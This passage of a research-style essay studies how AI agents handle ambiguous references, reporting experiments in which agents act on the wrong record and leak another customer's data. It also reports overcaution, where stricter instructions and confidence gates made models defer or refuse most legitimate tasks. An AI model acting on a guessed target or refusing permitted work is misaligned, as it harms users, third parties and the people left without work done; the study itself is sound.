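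The researchers varied whether one or two records fit the description and how much the search revealed. Each agent ran each combination 80 times, five times per template. The main group consisted of 36 agents built on models from many vendors. They also tested the three newest models available to them from Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. The table shows how often each took the action.

| What the search returned | Records that fit | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
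|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 1 | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| First match, with no sign of another | 2 | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| First match, with a note that others may exist | 2 | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| First match, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 2 | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| First match and a count of two | 2 | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 2 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

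The earlier agents acted almost as often when there was a hidden second record as when there was none. We would expect this from the limit result, although the records differed slightly between runs.

A count of matching records is as conclusive as a list in showing that more than one fits, but it had much less effect on the earlier agents. With a count, 23 of the 36 acted in more than half of their runs, compared with six when the search listed both records. Some agents rarely acted even when there was only one match, so their caution with two is hard to interpret. The 18 that acted reliably on a single record acted in an average of 65% of runs with a count and 24% with a list. Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked, so they had not simply missed it.

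The earlier agents could have found the second record with one more search. When they opened it first, they acted in 8% of runs, compared with 74% of the other runs. Agents chose whether to look, so the more cautious ones may have been more likely to open the record. Caution probably doesn't explain the whole difference, which was still 48 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same agent on the same template.

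Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the counted record from 8% to 95% and reduced the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%. When there was only one record, it still acted in 96% of high-effort runs, so the extra reasoning had not made it cautious in general.

The three newest models' caution depended on whether the search tool showed that there might be a second record. When the tool gave a count of matching records, they opened every one and never acted, but when it gave no sign of a second record, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. A vague note that other matches might exist also made them cautious when there was just one record, and they acted in only 4% to 13% of those runs.

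Prompting had a similar drawback. The researchers added a line telling agents not to choose for the user when a description fits more than one record. When the search gave a count, this line cut how often the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. However, 16 of the 36 then acted in at most a quarter of runs when the search listed a single, unambiguous record. Only seven used the line selectively, acting on one record but usually not on two. When the search hid the second record, no agent's rate of acting with the line differed by more than nine percentage points between one record and two, as expected from the result about added checks.

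These percentages depend on the short system prompt and on 16 templates that the researchers wrote, so the comparisons between rows are more informative than the rates themselves. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same kind of behaviour in a separate test. Across 495 runs of ambiguous tasks, 11 models should have asked before changing anything, but they made a change first in 38.8% of runs.

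### When the user says there is only one

A user can also state outright that there is only one record. Zhao and colleagues added a sentence such as "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" to the instruction, while the search still reported two. Among the 18 agents that acted reliably on one record, the rate of acting rose from 65% to 78%. Across all 31 agents that ran this test, it rose by about seven points, which could be chance. For GLM-4.7, adding the sentence cut the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 79% to 5% and raised the share in which it acted from 9% to 95%. The newest models read both records every time and never acted.

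Agents responded differently when the false claim was about the record they were about to change. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete the folder "Q3 Drafts" and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows that it contains one item. The 27 agents that acted reliably when such claims were true acted in 28% of runs when a count contradicted the user and 29% when the tool listed the item itself, so a count worked as well as a list. When the user did not say the folder was empty, these agents acted in about two thirds of runs, which did not breach the standard because the user had claimed nothing.

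Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents check a claim against the record they intend to change, but trust a claim about any other record unless they can see that record. The two sets of tasks also differed in wording and subject, so the experiments do not establish the cause.

The form of the instruction affected how often agents acted on an ambiguous reference, even when the search listed both candidates. When the instruction named a unique record and then an ambiguous one, 29 of the 36 agents acted on the ambiguous one in at least a third of runs. When the task was to send a record's details to a third party, five agents sent them in at least 90% of runs despite seeing two matches.

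### How often tools hide records

To see whether tools in use have the same problem, Zhao and colleagues had a language model classify the source code of 418 lookup tools. The tools came from benchmarks, agent toolkits and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Among the toolkit and MCP server tools that limit how many results they return, 85, or 40%, did not indicate that more records existed. For 73 of those 85, the underlying service provided this information but the tool dropped it. For example, one tool for listing customers of the payment company Stripe leaves out the field in which Stripe reports that there are more.

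This should rarely be a problem when two people share a name, because 79 of the 85 tools return at least ten records and would normally show both. Only four of the 418 clearly return a single record when several could match, and three of those are in benchmarks. The risk is probably greater with common words. A search for "launch" in a large company's files could easily match more than ten documents, and the one the sender meant may not be among those returned.

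An agent that receives a shortened tool result may not request the rest. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from software that passes tool results to coding agents and found no case in which an agent requested the next part. The pattern did not hold in two other collections of logs, so it may be specific to that software.

MCP does not fill this gap. The Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) lets a server split four kinds of list into pages and mark that more pages exist, but it does not cover the results of ordinary tool calls. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) has required a label on every result. Ordinary results are labelled "complete", which means that the tool needs no further input. A search that returned ten of 200 matching records would still have this label.

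The other label, "input_required", is more useful here. A server can use it to reply to a call by requesting a missing detail, and the agent's software then repeats the call with the answer (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). A search tool could use this to request a detail that distinguishes two candidates, such as a street address.

### Two customers with the same name and zip code

Zhao and colleagues tested that idea in the retail part of tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests. One of its tools looks up a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. In the original data no two customers share both, so the tool always finds the right person. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code to each of the 87 tasks in which the customer could give a zip code but no email address. Thirteen earlier agents ran every task, with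 a language model playing the customer.

They compared four lookups. The original returned only the first match. The complete lookup returned the account ID of every match. The masked lookup also returned every match, along with the street name and a partly hidden house number. The street check returned no account until the agent supplied a street address that matched exactly one.

The table gives the results when the simulated customer knew their own street address and would give it if asked. A wrong-account change means the agent altered the second customer's records or used that customer's payment method. A data leak means the agent told the user something from the second customer's profile or orders, such as an email address or order number. The researchers separately counted cases where the agent mentioned only the second customer's street name, using the 79 tasks in which that name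 did not also appear in the real customer's records.

| Lookup | Wrong-account changes | Data leaks | Other customer's street named | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second customer | – | – | – | 66.0% |
| Original, second customer first in the database | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| Original, average of both orders | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Complete, average of both orders | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
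| Masked, average of both orders | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

The original lookup caused no wrong-account changes or data leaks when the real customer came first in the database. When the second customer came first, agents nearly always opened that account and assumed it was the user's. It contained none of the orders the user was asking about, which explains why the agents completed so few tasks. The missing orders were also a clue that the account was wrong, but in most of the conversations with a wrong-account change, the agents did not question the account before changing it.

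The complete lookup gave agents a reason to doubt, and wrong-account changes became much rarer. But agents often read both profiles to work out which was right, and then repeated details from the wrong one to the customer. The masked lookup mostly prevented this but introduced a smaller leak, because agents read out the options for the customer to choose from, including the other customer's street name.

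The street check avoided both problems by doing the comparison on the server. When two customers matched, it returned an error with the number of matches and a request for a street address. The agent could see the ambiguity and which question would resolve it, but it never saw the other customer's details, so it could not leak them or choose the wrong account.

The zeros in the last row follow from this design, as long as the customer tells the truth. The experimental finding is that completion with the check was about the same as with a single customer, and no agent's completion rate fell by more than six points.

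The newest models needed this help too. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol each ran 40 of the tasks. Claude changed the wrong account in 11 conversations and GPT in seven with the original lookup, the second customer first, and a simulated customer who had only the details in the original task. The complete lookup eliminated these errors, but they completed only 17 and 19 tasks, even with a customer who knew the street. With the street check they completed 35 and 29, close to the 36 and 31 they completed without a second customer.

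The researchers also tried stricter instructions: a note that other customers might match and a rule that a match does not prove who the user is. The two newest models then stopped changing the wrong account, but only because they almost never changed any account. Even when there was only one customer, they completed two of 80 tasks with the stricter instructions and 67 without them.

The street check both named the useful detail and withheld the candidates, so it is unclear which of these caused its effect. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a complete lookup with an instruction to ask for the street would work as well. They also did not test customers who lie or do not know their address. Anyone who knows a customer's street can pass the check, so a real service would need a separate way to verify identity.

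### When the sender is another agent

All of these experiments had a person, or a model playing one, give the instruction. Applying them to handoffs between agents is an inference.

The limit result carries over most directly, because its proof does not depend on who wrote the instruction. It also applies to a case closer to silent referential mismatch, in which both worlds contain the same announcement and the same launch plan, and differ only in which one the orchestrator means by "the launch document". If the brief and everything else the subagent can read are identical, it will behave the same way in both worlds. If it edits the announcement in 80% of runs, edits the plan in 10%, and asks in the other 10%, it will edit the wrong file 10% of the time when the orchestrator meant the announcement and 80% of the time when it meant the plan. Listing both files would show the subagent that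 there was something to ask, but not which file the orchestrator meant.

A list of candidates cannot help the receiving agent if the brief has already ruled out the right one. GPT-5, for example, turned a question about a novel into a question about Lord Huron's song of the same name. Its subagent could have searched a complete list of songs without finding any reason to doubt the brief.

The acting rates are less likely to carry over, because a brief from an orchestrator usually contains more than the one or two sentences in these tests, and receivers may treat instructions from agents differently from those of users. Still, the finding about "there is only one" suggests a risk. An orchestrator that has seen one launch document might describe it as the only one in the folder, and a subagent might then believe this without checking. The invented brief also resembles the compound and sending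 tasks, since it asks for two actions and the second is to send a file to someone.

Disclosure would also have to work differently, because a subagent normally reports back only when it finishes. Reporting a doubt then could satisfy the third condition for an edit to a shared file, which the orchestrator could reverse, but not for an email that has already been sent.

A version of the street check could be useful in handoffs if the sender has the detail that separates the candidates. An address book could refuse to return any Alex until the subagent supplied a department. The orchestrator in the example has the information that Alex Moreno works in legal, and it would do best to include this in the brief because a subagent may have no easy way to ask. But an orchestrator without the department might make one up, as GPT-5 did with the authors of recent books. The address book would then return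 an error if nobody named Alex worked in the invented department, but it would return the wrong Alex if one worked there.

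## Asking, refusing, stating an assumption or guessing

A subagent that has searched the address book and found both Alex Moreno and Alex Chen can ask, refuse, state an assumption or guess. The best choice depends on how likely its preferred reading is to be right, how much harm the wrong one would do, and whether anyone is available to answer a question or catch a mistake.

### Looking it up first

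Before choosing any of these, the subagent can look for more evidence. The edit history might show that someone worked on the customer announcement that afternoon, and a policy document might state that legal approves all announcements. If a lookup leaves only one candidate, the subagent can act, and asking the sender anyway would be over-asking.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's help. If an agent searches for the missing information on one task itself, that person is free to help with the others. But an agent can also do other work while it waits for an answer, which can make asking immediately more attractive.

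Lookups also take time, and reading every candidate's record can expose private details, as it did in the retail experiment with two customers of the same name. Some facts can't be looked up because they exist only in the sender's context. If the manager mentioned the new launch date of 10 March only in conversation, the subagent could search the whole shared folder without finding it.

### How the four responses differ

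A receiver that asks for clarification holds back any action that depends on the answer. It can still do other parts of the job, such as changing the date in the announcement while it asks which Alex should get it. Asking works best when someone can readily answer and a mistake would have serious consequences. It usually fails by wasting time, either because the question was trivial or because the person or agent asked didn't know the answer.

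A stated assumption has to name the chosen reading in enough detail for someone else to notice a mistake. For example, "I sent the announcement to Alex Chen at the partner company, but there is also an Alex in legal" is specific enough, while "I sent it to Alex" could refer to either person. This response suits actions that are easy to undo, but it only works if someone reads the statement in time to correct a mistake.

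A receiver that refuses a task hands it back instead of asking for clarification and waiting for an answer. The difference can be small in practice, because a subagent that can return only a final message also hands the task back to the orchestrator when it asks a question. Refusing makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and nobody can resolve the doubt. It fails when one question would have been enough, or when the reason given is so vague that the sender repeats the same brief.

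Guessing is reasonable when a mistake would hardly matter, but a successful guess hides the fact that the instructions were unclear. *Silent disambiguation is the semantic analogue of tool fallback*, a short research note, compares such guessing to an agent working around a broken tool without reporting it. In both cases, the finished task doesn't show whether the instructions were sufficient or the agent improvised well. An orchestrator whose vague briefs keep working therefore has little reason to write more careful ones.

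### What each response costs

A receiver can decide whether to ask, refuse, state an assumption or guess by comparing the expected loss of each. If *p* is the probability that the receiver's preferred reading is right, and *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong one, the expected loss from guessing is (1 − *p*)*L*.

If the receiver states its assumption, the assumption is right with probability *p*. When it is wrong, someone corrects it in time with probability *d*, and undoing the action causes a loss of *u*. An uncorrected mistake causes a loss of *L*. Writing and reading the statement always adds a loss of *s*, so the average loss is (1 − *p*)[(1 − *d*)*L* + *du*] + *s*.

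The loss from asking is *c*, which includes the delay and the time of whoever answers. We assume for now that the answer is always right. The loss from refusing is *R*, which covers the delay to the work and the effort of handing it back.

As an example, suppose all the costs are measured in minutes of someone's time, and *p* = 0.8, *c* = 5, *d* = 0.6, *s* = 0.5 and *R* = 15. These numbers and the four situations in the table are invented.

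| Possible mistake | *L* | *u* | Guess | State | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a document that colleagues rely on | 100 | 10 | 20 | 9.7 | **5** | 15 |
| Editing a draft that few people use | 10 | 2 | 2 | **1.54** | 5 | 15 |
| Opening the wrong file to check a spelling | 1 | 0.5 | **0.2** | 0.64 | 5 | 15 |
| Deleting a folder when nobody can answer or correct (*d* = 0) | 1,000 | – | 200 | 200.5 | – | **15** |

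In the first row, for example, the expected loss from stating is 0.2 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10) + 0.5 = 9.7. Each of the four responses has the lowest expected loss in at least one row, although the receiver is equally sure of its reading in every row.

Asking takes less time on average than guessing when *p* is less than 1 − *c*/*L*, where *p* is the probability that the receiver's guess is right, *c* is the time a question takes, and *L* is the time lost to a wrong guess. If a question takes five minutes, the receiver should be at least 50% sure before guessing when a wrong guess would lose 10 minutes, 95% sure when it would lose 100, and 99.5% sure when it would lose 1,000.

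Stating the assumption behind a guess is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *u*) is greater than *s*. If *u* is always a tenth of *L* and the other numbers stay the same, guessing is best when *L* is below about 4.6, stating is best from there to about 49, and asking is best above that.

Refusing can't have the lowest penalty while getting a reliable answer carries a penalty of only 5. When nobody can answer, stating an assumption still has a lower penalty than refusing for losses up to about 158, as long as someone corrects 60% of mistakes in time. If nobody can correct mistakes either, refusing has the lowest penalty once the loss exceeds 75.

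The calculation treats the brief as one choice, but "send it to Alex" contains two uncertain references. If the subagent is 80% sure of the document and, independently, 80% sure of the person, it has only a 64% chance of getting both right. If a mistake carries a loss of 100, the average loss from guessing is then 36, whereas the subagent could ask about both in one message. Similarly, if an orchestrator will use "large customers" in 20 briefs, one answer about what it means can prevent 20 mistakes.

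### The value of an answer

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected benefit of learning something before acting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). In the first row of the table, the subagent's best option without asking is to state its assumption, at a cost of 9.7. A reliable answer would save all of that, so it is worth 9.7. Asking costs 5, so the subagent should ask. In the second row, an answer is worth only 1.54, so the subagent shouldn't ask.

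The value of an answer depends on what the agent would do differently, so the most uncertain point is not always the best one to ask about. A subagent might have no idea whether to send the announcement as a file or a link, but be 90% sure which Alex should get it. Asking about Alex would probably prevent more harm, even though asking about the format would remove more uncertainty.

REVOIR, the agent that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested, uses a language model to make this kind of estimate. It first lists several things the user might mean and weighs how well each fits the conversation. It drafts possible questions, predicts how a user with each meaning would answer, and scores the action it would take after each answer. It also scores acting immediately, including the benefit of any correction the user might make afterwards. REVOIR asks only if asking scores higher after subtracting the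 burden on the user.

The researchers compared REVOIR with methods that ask clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty about what the user means. On a set of ambiguous questions where the agent's first answer was final, those methods gave answers similar in quality to REVOIR's. But with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as REVOIR did.

In another test, asking more questions did not guarantee better work. Agents prepared meals in a simulated household for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from. A model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked.

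Ordinary reasoning models did not weigh the value of asking in this way. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the reasoning effort above "low", the models asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, gpt-oss-120b became much more careful at high effort. The difference may be that gpt-oss-120b could find the second record with its own tools, whereas in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments only the user knew what the question meant.

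Dong and colleagues tested their value-of-information method on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best methods they had tuned by hand for each task. They write that some existing approaches rely on brittle confidence thresholds that need tuning for each task, and that others ignore how much the stakes differ between decisions.

Both studies concern an agent and its user, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated the user with a language model. The reasoning should also apply to handoffs between agents, though the numbers may not. Another agent can often answer with less effort than a person, which favours asking, but its answer may be less reliable.

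### Where the calculation goes wrong

The least reliable input is *p*. If a search tool returns only Alex Chen, the subagent may set *p* close to 1 and conclude that guessing has almost no expected loss. But suppose the address book actually contains two people named Alex, and the sender is equally likely to mean either. If a wrong guess carries a loss of 100, the expected loss is 50. REVOIR presumably has the same weakness when the user's real meaning is not on its list of possibilities.

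When stakes are high, small errors in *p* matter. If a wrong guess causes a loss equivalent to 1,000 minutes and asking takes five, the agent should guess if it is 99.9% sure but ask if it is 99% sure. Probably no agent can tell these two levels of confidence apart when interpreting a name in a brief. For severe and irreversible actions, a rule that requires evidence, such as the look-or-ask standard, is probably safer than an estimate.

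The value of stating an assumption depends on *d*, the chance that someone reads the statement and corrects a mistake in time. In the first row of the table, stating is better than asking only if *d* is above 0.86. An orchestrator that reads every report closely, and still has the manager's conversation in its context, might catch enough mistakes in file edits to reach that level. For an email, *d* is close to zero if the subagent reports only after sending it. The statement then makes it easier to apologize for the mistake but doesn't prevent it. The receiver also has to write the statement, and most agents in the reversible-act test by Zhao and colleagues often left it out.

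Asking can also fail because the answer may be wrong. If the answer is wrong with probability *q* and the receiver acts on it, the expected cost of asking is *c* + *qL*. In the first row of the table, asking then costs less than stating an assumption only if fewer than 4.7% of answers are wrong. With a loss of 1,000, even a 1% error rate triples the cost of asking, from 5 to 15.

A sending agent may well invent an answer when its context doesn't contain one, and the receiver can't tell an invented detail from a real one by how confident it sounds. GPT-5 did something similar when it named the wrong authors in its briefs about recent books, but it wasn't answering a subagent's questions, so this doesn't indicate how large *q* would be.

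### Whom to ask

The sender is usually the best one to ask first, because it wrote the handoff, may still have the relevant history in its context, and can often answer without interrupting anyone. For example, if the orchestrator's history contains the decision that Alex Moreno must approve the announcement, the orchestrator can answer in one message.

However, the sender can report only its own reading of the task. If GPT-5's subagent had asked whether *The Night We Met* was a song or a book, GPT-5 would presumably have replied that it was a song, because it had assumed so. Only the user could have corrected the mistake.

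A receiver can test an answer by asking where it comes from. A quote from the manager's message about legal approval is good evidence, but an orchestrator that replies "Alex Moreno" and can't point to anything in its history may be guessing too. An email address or file path also helps, because the receiver can check that it exists and belongs to the right person or document. Asking for a source takes an extra message, so it makes sense mainly before actions where a mistake would be serious.

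The question should go to a person when the sender has no source for its answer, when its answer conflicts with what the tools show, when the doubt is about what the person wants rather than what the sender wrote, or when the action needs that person's permission. In Claude Code, most subagents can't ask the user directly, so the orchestrator has to pass the question on. This is another handoff, and "Which Alex?" may mean little to a manager who is thinking about something else, so the subagent should include the candidates, the action it is about to take, and the reason it can't choose.

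*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research by Adamczyk and Bailey, who found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their tasks, and by Mark and colleagues, who measured how long people take to recover from one. An orchestrator with several subagents could reduce the disruption by collecting their questions and asking them together, as long as no subagent acts on the doubtful term in the meantime.

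Suresh Babu and Indukuri recommend that a clarifying question name the candidates and include a detail that tells them apart, such as each person's surname and team. This is easier to answer than "Which Alex do you mean?", but it can mislead someone if the right Alex is not on the list. The simulated customers in the retail experiment often picked an account that the agent had listed, even though they had no way of knowing which was theirs. Adding "or someone else" to the question is a simple precaution.

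### A gate that checks the target

The gates that Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested make an agent stop when a target is uncertain. The researchers separate two things that an agent can get right or wrong when it acts, the tool and the target, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Right target | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| **Right tool** | Success | Entity binding failure |
| **Wrong tool** | Wrong tool only | Both wrong |

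Emailing an announcement to Alex Chen instead of Alex Moreno is an entity binding failure, but a test that checks only whether the agent chose the email tool would mark it correct. An action with several targets, such as a recipient and an attachment, counts as a failure if any one of them is wrong.

Their gate sits between choosing a tool and running it. It first identifies the targets the tool needs, then retrieves candidates for each and scores how well they fit, from 0 to 1. The action goes ahead only if the best score is above a confidence threshold, *τ*, and beats the second-best score by more than a margin, *δ*. Otherwise the agent asks or defers.

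Suppose *τ* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.2, and the gate gives Alex Moreno 0.85 and Alex Chen 0.75. Moreno passes the confidence threshold but leads Chen by only 0.1, less than the required 0.2, so the subagent has to ask. Without the margin, the gate would let an agent act when two candidates were nearly tied. In the experiments, the researchers implemented this rule by prompting the models to compare candidates. They did not train or calibrate a separate scoring system, so the results do not show which thresholds work best.

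Five models each did 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. They did every task with each of six methods, for 1,800 runs, or 300 per method. Four methods had the agent choose a tool and a target directly, in some cases after filtering the tools or retrieving candidates. The other two used a gate, and one of these also required the agent to record its evidence for each target.

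| Method | Completed correctly | Acted on wrong target | Asked or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four methods without a gate | 74–75% | 24–26% | 0–1% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

The comparison favours the gates in one respect, because the other methods were supposed to act every time. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that different prompts or an explicit rule about asking might have made agents using those methods safer. The study therefore shows that stopping prevents wrong actions, but not that an agent needs a gate in order to stop.

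The gates also stopped far more often than necessary. The published percentages imply that only five of the 60 tasks, or 25 of each method's 300 runs, were truly ambiguous, meaning that the available information did not identify one target. The confidence gate deferred in 205 runs, so 180 of its deferrals were on tasks that the agent could have resolved. The gate with recorded evidence made 197 such deferrals. The study reports no over-clarification, but its measure counts only tasks with a single plausible candidate, whereas the definition of over-asking used here includes these unnecessary deferrals.

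Under the cost model, the confidence gate might still be worthwhile if wrong actions do enough damage. Agents that acted directly, with no filtering or retrieval, chose the wrong target in 78 runs. If every deferral leads to a correct answer at cost *c*, and each wrong action causes a loss *L*, the gate is cheaper when 78*L* is greater than 205*c*, which means *L* must be more than about 2.6 times *c*. If a question takes five minutes, the loss has to be equivalent to about 13 minutes. If nobody answers and each deferral costs 15 minutes, the loss has to be about 39 minutes. This would justify a gate on emails to people outside the company, but not on opening documents to read them.

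A more selective gate could do much better, because the mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of task. Without a gate or any filtering, agents were wrong in every run of the calendar tasks that depended on time, typically because they rescheduled an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch event. They also acted in every run of the truly ambiguous tasks. These two kinds of task account for 65 of the 78 wrong actions. The other 13 came from tasks involving shared names or projects that appeared in several systems, where agents were wrong 20% of the time. Agents made no mistakes on tasks with several document versions, similar accounts or near-duplicate records.

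In this test, an agent's chance of being right ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the kind of reference. A confidence threshold works well only if the agent's confidence varies in the same way. With 60 tasks in an artificial environment, the study can't establish that dates are always harder than document versions, but a developer could run a similar test on their own system and require higher confidence for the kinds of reference the agent gets wrong most often.

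The developer could also adjust the thresholds to the stakes. Suresh Babu and Indukuri rank actions from low risk, such as reading, to critical, such as deleting, but they use the ranks to weigh mistakes, not to set *τ* or *δ*. Under the cost model, it would make sense to raise *τ* as the possible loss grows. By including the recorded evidence in its report, an agent also states its assumption.

### What developers tell their models

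Model developers also publish guidance on when to ask, but it relies on judgment instead of numbers. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, the model should consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This resembles the value-of-information argument, in which a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does.

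OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives agents more freedom. It describes agentic settings as ones where the model is expected to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In terms of the cost model, the agent should act on a reasonable reading when the possible loss is small and become more careful as that loss grows.

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection describes how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This fits the principle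 of looking for the answer before asking. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that an earlier update, in August, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The phrase "the launch document" has such a premise when the folder contains two launch documents, because it implies that there is only one.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), compares the new version with the previous one. By his account, a model that receives an ambiguous question should cover all the possibilities if it can, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. Covering all the possibilities works well for a question, since an answer can give the release dates of both the song and the novel, but it works badly for many actions. A subagent that emailed the announcement to both Alexes would certainly send it to the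 wrong person.

Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI changed its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from a root-level rule, which users can't override, to a user-level one, which they can. So a user who wants brief reports could presumably tell the model to leave out the details that make a stated assumption useful.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe as a detailed account of the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. They write that it plays a crucial role in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. This difference may matter less for an ambiguous brief than for other questions, because a rule to ask "as appropriate" also leaves the model to judge how likely and how harmful a mistake would be.

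Anthropic advises developers who use Claude Code to put file paths and decisions in a subagent's prompt. This lets the sender raise *p* before the receiver has to choose a response. In the invented brief, the orchestrator would need to add only three words, "Moreno, in legal", which is less work than any of the four responses would be for the receiver.

Published guidance describes intended behaviour, and models don't always follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade press, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's earlier published compliance tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those tests covered only text interactions and left agentic settings for later, so they don't measure whether an agent with an email tool would stop to ask which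 Alex to write to.

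## Why models answer when they have noticed an ambiguity

A subagent that emails the wrong Alex may have gone wrong at any of three points. It may be unable to tell that the name fits two people, even when asked. It may be able to tell when asked, but not have considered it while working on the brief. Or it may have noticed the ambiguity and sent the email anyway.

A direct question, such as "Is this instruction ambiguous?", tests only the first ability, and it prompts the model to look for a problem. A log of the agent's actions shows whether it has the last. The middle ability is harder to observe, and the best evidence for it is usually the reasoning some models write before they act.

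Zhao and colleagues have some evidence on all three. Most of the earlier agents that could report a count of two matching records when asked still acted in at least a quarter of their runs. Many also mentioned the count in their reasoning, so they had noticed it without help. A vaguer signal had even less effect. When the search result included a note that other records might match, most agents said, if asked, that more might exist, but most of those agents still acted in the majority of their runs.

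### Knowing but not showing

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared the first ability with the last. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset based on real Google searches. Annotators had labelled 575 of the questions ambiguous and 425 unambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The dataset also contains 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each with a single meaning.

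The researchers ran three evaluations on ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1. In the first, the models had to answer each question, and the researchers measured accuracy. In the second, the models received a definition of ambiguity and had to classify each question as ambiguous or not. In the third, another model, GPT-5-nano, labeled each answer from the first evaluation as "refused", "asked a clarifying question", "answered", or "only answered". A reply could get several labels, since it could both answer and ask, but "only answered" excluded any reply that also refused or asked.

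The table shows how often each model called a question ambiguous in the second evaluation, and how often it asked for clarification in the first. The last column covers runs in which the model also received Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: unambiguous questions | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked, with passages |
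|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
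| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 recognised 434 of the 575 ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but requested clarification on only two. Refusals were also rare, at less than 2% for every model.

However, the first column overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B labeled 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the unambiguous ones, so its labels hardly distinguished the two. On average, the ten models applied the label to 62% of ambiguous questions and 49% of unambiguous ones. Much of the apparent recognition may therefore be a tendency to apply the label once someone raises the possibility of ambiguity. The few clarifying questions were no better targeted. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked the most, asked them slightly more often in response to unambiguous questions (5.4%) than ambiguous ones.

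GPT-5-nano's labels also contain errors. It marked 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as answers, 0.3% as asking and none as refusing. It should therefore have labelled at least 99% "only answered", but it gave that label to 91.7%. Errors of this size could change a 1% asking rate, but would not bring it near the recognition rates.

Adding the Wikipedia passages reduced the ten models' average rate of asking for clarification on ambiguous questions from 1.2% to 0.4%, while their accuracy on those questions rose from 46% to 55%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. Yet in the judging task, the passages made the models slightly better at telling ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. The share of unambiguous questions they called ambiguous fell from 49% to 38%, while the share of ambiguous questions they called ambiguous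 fell only from 62% to 59%.

When models did recognise an ambiguity, their explanations mentioned shared names more often than people's did. They mentioned scope, such as whether a question is about a whole war or one battle, much less often than people's did. If this carries over to handoffs, a receiver may more easily notice that "Alex" could mean more than one person than that "the sales figures" could cover a region or the whole company.

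### Whether people ask

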